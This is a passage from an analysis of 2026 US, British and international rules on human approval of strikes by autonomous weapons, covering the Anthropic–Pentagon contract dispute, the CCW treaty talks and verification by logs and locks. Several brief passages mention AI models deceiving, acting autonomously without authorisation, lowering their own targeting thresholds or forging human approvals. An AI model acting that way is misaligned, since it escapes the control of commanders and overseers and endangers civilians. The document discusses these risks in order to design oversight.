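The committee also took large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which shows how drafting can weaken such requirements. It requires supervision, intervention and manual control only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A Harpy-style drone is designed to operate without anyone watching for targets. Its manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate given that design, which would exempt the weapon that most needs the rule.

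Other parts of Kelly's bill are stronger. The Pentagon could not field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision until independent testers had tried to jam and deceive it and the Pentagon's testing director had certified it. A significant software update would require new tests. Operators would practise identifying targets by hand so that they could still do so when the software failed. They could also report problems without fear of reprisal.

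The committee's draft would give the testing director's office more weapons to examine, by making it check that systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Counting the near misses

The committee would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version is modelled on the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use. It would include any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

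That clause could supply the evidence most lacking in the argument over human approval. If a system wrongly selected 40 targets in a year and people stopped 30 of the strikes, a record of only the ten that went ahead would give no sign that the approvers had done anything. Including the near misses would show that they caught 75% of the errors. If they had caught only two, the fuller record would show that the approval step was failing.

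The figures would still be incomplete, because nobody would record a mistaken target if the mistake went unnoticed. Congress would also receive most of the results in classified briefings. But if the Pentagon kept such a record honestly, it would know within a year or two whether its approvers were useful enough to justify the delay they add.

### The nuclear ban and the waiver

The committee's draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. It is the only outright ban in the proposals on letting a machine decide to launch. Like the US-Chinese statement, it does not cover the early-warning software that informs the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt it.

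The draft does not directly address the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the senior review for ordinary weapons, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether that power would survive. If officials could waive a new standard in the first week of a war, it would protect people mainly in peacetime, when the weapons are not in use.

NOTUS reports another gap in the draft, which would forbid using AI to plan attacks unless the planners incorporate appropriate levels of human judgment, but doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. Both the 20-second veto and an hour spent reviewing the file might meet the requirement.

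### The House version and a stricter-sounding bill

The House committee's version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force.

The House rule would help investigators, who at present may have to work out afterwards who was in charge. But recording a supervisor's name does not give that person time to act, so if the system were badly designed, the rule would mostly establish in advance who would be blamed.

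A separate U.S. House bill from Representative Don Beyer, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use such a system for an intentionally lethal purpose. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the "or" makes oversight alone enough, and a human with only a veto would satisfy it. The decision to "use" a system could also mean the decision to switch it on.

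For five years, the bill would also require an operator to verify each target with a second source not produced by AI alone. This is a good safeguard against a recognition program that mistakes lorries for launchers. It might not have protected the school in Minab, because the outdated record reportedly came from human analysts and would have counted as a second source. Requiring the source to be recent and independent of the original file would be more useful than requiring it to be human. The bill exempts US missile defence, as most people on both sides of the debate would want.

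| Rule or proposal | What people must be able to do | Must a person approve each strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force | No |
| Senate committee's draft | The same, and also supervise, intervene and terminate | No |
| House committee's draft | Identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force | No |
| Beyer's bill | Oversee, approve or be in the loop for lethal use | No, because oversight is enough |

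Even the Pentagon's critics in Congress have mostly not proposed that a human approve every strike. They are arguing over how good the supervision must be, who checks the weapon and what records remain afterwards.

### The December text

On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text for the defence act. Their announcement describes it as a product of the committee's June bill and the bill the House passed on 22 July, but does not list which AI provisions remain. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day.

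The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and on the autonomy required of unmanned ships. Congress is therefore asking for more autonomy in some weapons while it debates limits on others. These sections do not bind the Pentagon until both chambers pass the same bill and it becomes law.

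The final act's effect on the launch decision will depend more on a few words than on its headings. If the act requires a means of termination only "when appropriate given system design", the requirement need not apply to weapons without a radio link. If it repeats the Directive's flexible phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, the phrase will become law and the Pentagon will be left to interpret it.

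### British policy

Britain has reached a similar position. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But under the policy, that involvement could be either real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand.

On that reading, British policy could also allow the drone in the valley. The commander set its limits on Monday, and a minister could call that involvement appropriate to the context. Britain could therefore switch a weapon from requiring human approval to allowing only a human veto, or to operating with no human involved in real time, without rewording the policy.

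British ministers have also resisted defining an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee urged them in 2023 to adopt a definition, but the government declined, partly because it feared that doing so would limit its options in international talks. Without a definition, Parliament has difficulty asking how many such weapons the armed forces have. Britain faces much the same pressure to automate as the United States. The 2025 defence review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would link sensors to weapons so that when one unit found a target, another could strike it within minutes.

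### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon also had to deal with rules its suppliers had written. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to AI contracts, so that companies could not forbid uses the law allows. Basumallik and colleagues quote the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

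A contract that permits "any lawful use" of an AI system sets no separate limit on delegating launch decisions to it, so whether delegation is allowed depends on the law, which is unsettled on this point. No US statute requires a person to approve a strike. The law of war applies to each attack whether a person or a machine launches it, and does not clearly forbid a machine from doing so.

Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon was already using, refused to drop its bans on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. Heyns's objection, by contrast, would apply even to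 a perfect machine.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company could dictate how it makes operational decisions.

If the Pentagon had no such plans, the restriction would have barely limited its operations in 2026, and Anthropic would have given up little by dropping it. The two sides fought over the clause because the Pentagon's plans could change while the contract was in force, and because "human involvement" can mean anything from approving a strike to switching the system on.

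### The break with Anthropic

On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The label restricts defence contractors' use of the company's products in their Pentagon work.

The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude still part of the Maven system, where it helped choose targets. Anthropic had refused to let Claude fire weapons, but that restriction did not cover its work in Maven, because people were supposed to make the launch decisions there.

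Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public stand. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The lawsuits concern whether the government may punish a supplier in this way, so neither court had to decide whether an AI system should be allowed to launch a strike.

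### Other suppliers' terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful uses but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

That condition makes the clause depend on Directive 3000.09, which requires human judgment but not human approval, so the clause forbids much less than it first appears to. OpenAI said the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. That would protect against the revision Trump ordered in June, but would only preserve the requirements of the 2023 edition.

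OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons. This rules out a drone using one of them to decide on a strike after losing its link, but it doesn't rule out an AI agent in a command post sending firing orders to missiles over a working network. Protection against that has to come from the contract's wording or from OpenAI's own staff and safeguards.

Other large suppliers have sought fewer limits on military use. xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses when it agreed to put Grok on classified systems. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

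Many weapons don't use these companies' models. The Bullfrog turret and the drones in Ukraine rely on small recognition programs, and companies such as Scout AI build weapons software as their main business. Even if every maker of large language models had adopted Anthropic's terms, armed forces could have delegated launch decisions to simpler software.

### Whether a supplier should hold a veto

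A company can limit the use of its product by refusing to sell it for some purpose, building in a block, or switching the service off. Refusing to sell is the easiest of these to justify. Engineers who know that their model misreads orders should be free not to put it in charge of missiles, just as the maker of a faulty fuse should be free not to sell it.

A supplier's refusal to let its models be used to make strike decisions has a limited effect when there are other sellers. If each supplier independently had an 80% chance of refusing, a sole supplier would block the use 80% of the time, but four suppliers would all refuse only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If each had a 50% chance, all four would refuse about 6% of the time. NSPM-11 makes a single refusal less effective by ordering the Pentagon to prepare for the rapid adoption of models "from multiple vendors". One company's refusal can delay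 delegation and start a public argument, as Anthropic's did, but it probably can't prevent delegation.

A block that takes effect during an operation is much harder to defend, because the company's staff can't see the launcher or the school and don't know what the commander knows. Li and colleagues found that some models refuse certain military scenarios, and a commander who can't predict these refusals would be reckless to rely on the system. If a model should hold fire in some situations, the armed forces need to know beforehand which ones they are and test for them.

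The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that a company allowed to forbid a use today may demand one tomorrow. This democratic argument is strongest where elected representatives have made a rule. They had made none on launch decisions, and the contract clause was filling that gap. If Congress openly decided that certain weapons may fire without human approval, a supplier that disagreed would still be entitled to refuse the work, but would have a much weaker claim to set the rule for everyone.

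The limits that AI suppliers set in contracts are difficult to enforce. A supplier may never learn how a classified unit uses its model, and a unit that breaks the terms has little reason to report it. A law enforced by inspectors could work better, as could a lock in the weapon that requires a person to authorise each launch.

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's draft of the defence act, would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about materially concerning behaviour in their models, including deception and unauthorised autonomous action. Contractors would have to certify every 90 days that their reports were still accurate, and notify the Secretary of Defense of any acute national security risk within 72 hours.

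This would leave the decision with the government, but a commander who switched the model to automatic fire after receiving the supplier's written warning that it confuses schools with barracks could not claim to have been merely careless. For that to work, the warning has to reach the commander as well as the Secretary's office, and the Senate draft's list of officials who must receive an urgent notice does not mention the units using the model.

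## The attempt to agree an international rule

A national rule binds only one side in a war, and a government that requires human approval for strikes may fear that its opponents won't. An international rule could ease that fear. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014, but in November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

### The forum and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. If each party were 99% likely to accept a text, independently of the others, the chance of all 128 accepting it would be only about 28%.

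In 2016, the parties set up a group of governmental experts, which agreed eleven guiding principles in 2019. These affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. They also call for legal reviews of new weapons. The United States helped draft them, according to the Lieber Institute. The principles aren't binding and leave open whether a person must approve each strike.

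In 2023, the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Many states favour a two-part rule. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot control well enough to obey the law, and regulate the others by limiting what they may attack, for how long and over how large an area. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers the group's earlier reports, which already included limits of this kind.

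This approach lets an AI system make some launch decisions, provided it operates within limits tight enough that a commander's earlier decision still covers the attack. An example is a drone mission of a few minutes over an empty field.

The group's July draft would have banned any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but asked for two additions:

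- A ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- A limit on the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning can be a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes.

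The first addition would rule out an automatic sentry gun that shoots at anyone who crosses a line, but it would still allow a drone that looks for tanks, even though tanks have crews. Neither addition would protect the school in the truck example, because a missile launcher is military by nature wherever it is parked. Protecting the school would require a limit on place or time, or a person checking before the strike.

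### What the September text covers

Under the adopted report, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technological components "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator.

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording is looser. It could cover a network in which one sensor finds a target, a program checks it and a distant launcher fires, even if different equipment does each job in the next attack. An AI agent that sends firing orders to ordinary missiles therefore fits this description more easily than it fits the US definition. But Sari warns that ordinary sensors might need legal review as weapon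 parts merely because they could contribute to an attack.

According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. On that reading, a gun turret that can fire by itself is an autonomous weapon even while its crew approves every shot. The United States says its own definitions focus on "the purpose or function for which the machine is being used". The advantage of the capability test is that a government can't take a weapon outside the definition by changing a setting, though the definition alone doesn't determine which setting the crew may use.

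The definition also doesn't fully cover launch decisions made by machines. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that the June draft applied only if the machine selected the target, which excluded weapons that only deliver force against a target a person chose in advance. The chair's explanation of the September text makes the same distinction. An order to attack any launcher in a valley leaves the selection to the machine, whereas an order to attack a particular formation does not. The text therefore probably doesn't apply when an operator marks a truck and software decides when to fire.

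Negotiators dropped several safeguards in the last week of talks. At a September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed what was still missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep a rule that only a human can change the targets and mission parameters. The absence of that rule matters most for AI agents, because an agent that lowers its own confidence threshold changes the commander's limits without the commander's approval.

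### Control or judgment

Supporters of meaningful human control want a person to understand, direct and be able to stop the use of force. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) used a softer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

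The compromise wording in September appears to have been "control and human judgment", which Italy described as exercised "directly or indirectly". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns. If it applies only to "judgment", a government could argue that it meets the requirement by having one program control another and a person exercise judgment before the mission.

The table applies the three standards to two earlier examples. The answers for the September text assume that it kept the July draft's ban on unpredictable effects.

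| Standard | A supervisor has 20 seconds to veto a strike beside a school | A drone with no radio link hunts launchers in a valley for twelve hours |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Fails if the supervisor can't understand the situation in time | Fails, because nobody can stop the attack |
| September 2026 text | Unclear, because control may be indirect | Depends on whether the commander could anticipate and limit the effects |
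| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Could pass | Could pass |

The United States argues that no single threshold suits both a counter-drone gun under attack and a loitering munition over a city. That is true, but it is a reason to set different limits for different weapons, as the two-part approach does, rather than to let each government choose its own. Russia also calls human control important and wants states to decide what form it takes. The major powers therefore disagree more about who decides how much human control is enough than about whether there should be any.

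Existing law may also be stricter than its defenders suggest. In a separate paper, Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object selected for attack. If so, a commander who approves a type of target in advance has not finished verifying the truck that a drone later finds. A government that says existing law is enough would then have to explain how anyone finishes verifying that truck.

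### The review conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the September report. According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate such a protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

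The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Israel has long opposed a new treaty for similar reasons, but both accounts of the conference focus on Russia and the United States.

Supporters of a treaty made concessions through the last night of talks. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will not decide whether it will be binding until the experts have drafted it.

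Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, regards this as a defeat, while the Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward". People have made too much of the change of verb. UN committees with mandates to "elaborate" a convention have produced binding treaties, including the 2024 convention on cybercrime, and drafting a whole instrument goes further than listing its elements. The larger problem is that the mandate doesn't guarantee a binding result and requires consensus throughout, so Russia or the United States could take part for two years and then refuse to be bound.

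The number of states that want a treaty depends on the question asked. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 governments are ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, up from 42 that made a joint statement in September 2025. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) says 66 of them were parties to the convention.

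Halfway through the conference, the coalition published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is weaker than the headline. Figures above 100 have also circulated, possibly because they use a looser definition of support. The safest reading is that at least 70 states were ready to start from the existing draft and about 98 didn't object to binding rules in principle. A two-thirds rule would require the support of 86 of the 128 parties, but under consensus a single party can block agreement.

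### Why inspecting the weapon reveals little

Even a binding rule would be hard to verify, because the same missile battery could run with human approval during an inspection and with only a human veto afterwards. Inspecting the code wouldn't solve this, because it would show only that both modes exist. Governments are also unlikely to hand over the code. Before joining the September consensus, Turkey put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The convention also has no inspectors.

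### What inspectors could check instead

Records are the most promising alternative. Each launch could generate a signed entry with the times of the alert and the approval and the approving officer's identity. A government could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's entries, which would expose any later change without revealing their contents. Inspectors could ask to see a random sample. If 5% of launches had no approval, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

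A cheating government could leave those launches out of the log. Inspectors could look for missing entries by comparing the log with missile stocks. If 500 missiles have gone and the log has 450 entries, the government has to account for the other 50. This works for expensive missiles but poorly for small drones that factories make by the hundred thousand. Inspectors could also look at the times in the log. A thousand approvals that each came three seconds after the alert would suggest that nobody was checking.

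A program could also forge the approvals. Tests would help if the weapon had a lock that software couldn't bypass and only an officer's physical key could open. Inspectors could choose weapons at random, present each with a target, withhold the key and confirm that it doesn't fire. Without such a lock, the test would show only how the weapon was set that day.

Governments could also declare their procedures, including how long a review takes and how many people conduct it. Six approvers who spend five minutes on each strike can review 72 an hour. If their unit launches 400 in an hour, the declaration is false or the unit has stopped following it. Outside observers can sometimes count strikes without anyone's permission. In September, the United States suggested voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges would give observers written procedures to compare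 with what armed forces do, though the exchanges themselves wouldn't verify anything.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to verify than a requirement that a human approve each strike. Governments are most tempted to switch to automatic fire in wartime, when they are unlikely to admit inspectors. But an enemy may capture their weapons, and a drone's stored target profiles could show that it was set to search for people.

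### A treaty outside the convention

States that want binding rules could negotiate them without the states that don't, as has happened twice. In 1996, the CCW's parties agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they signed in 1997. Norway started a similar process after the CCW's 2006 review conference couldn't agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, and that process led to a ban in 2008. About 160 states now belong to the mine treaty and more than 100 to the cluster-munition treaty. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither.

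Both treaties made the weapons harder to justify politically, and the United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines without joining. That restraint has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty.

These precedents are better models for a ban on weapons that target people than for a rule about human approval. The ICRC's proposed ban borrows from the mine treaty, which covers devices that explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A government can destroy its mines in front of witnesses, but it can't do the same with a missile battery's automatic mode, which it may need to stop incoming missiles.

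Russia said in September that moving the talks out of the CCW would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned against it, because the CCW includes states with very different military capabilities and security interests. Their concern has some force, because Israel, Russia and the United States would probably stay outside a new treaty. Israel makes the Harpy, Russia makes the V2U, and the United States makes many of the systems closest to making launch decisions. At first, a new treaty would mainly bind countries that buy such weapons or fight alongside the countries that make them.

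That could still matter. Britain, for example, belongs to both earlier treaties and buys many American weapons, so a manufacturer that wanted British orders might have to build in a lock. Supporters could also start separate talks in 2027 while the expert group drafts its instrument, and those talks might give Russia and the United States a reason to compromise. If supporters wait until the end of 2028 and consensus fails again, they will be trying to restrict weapons that more armed forces have already bought.
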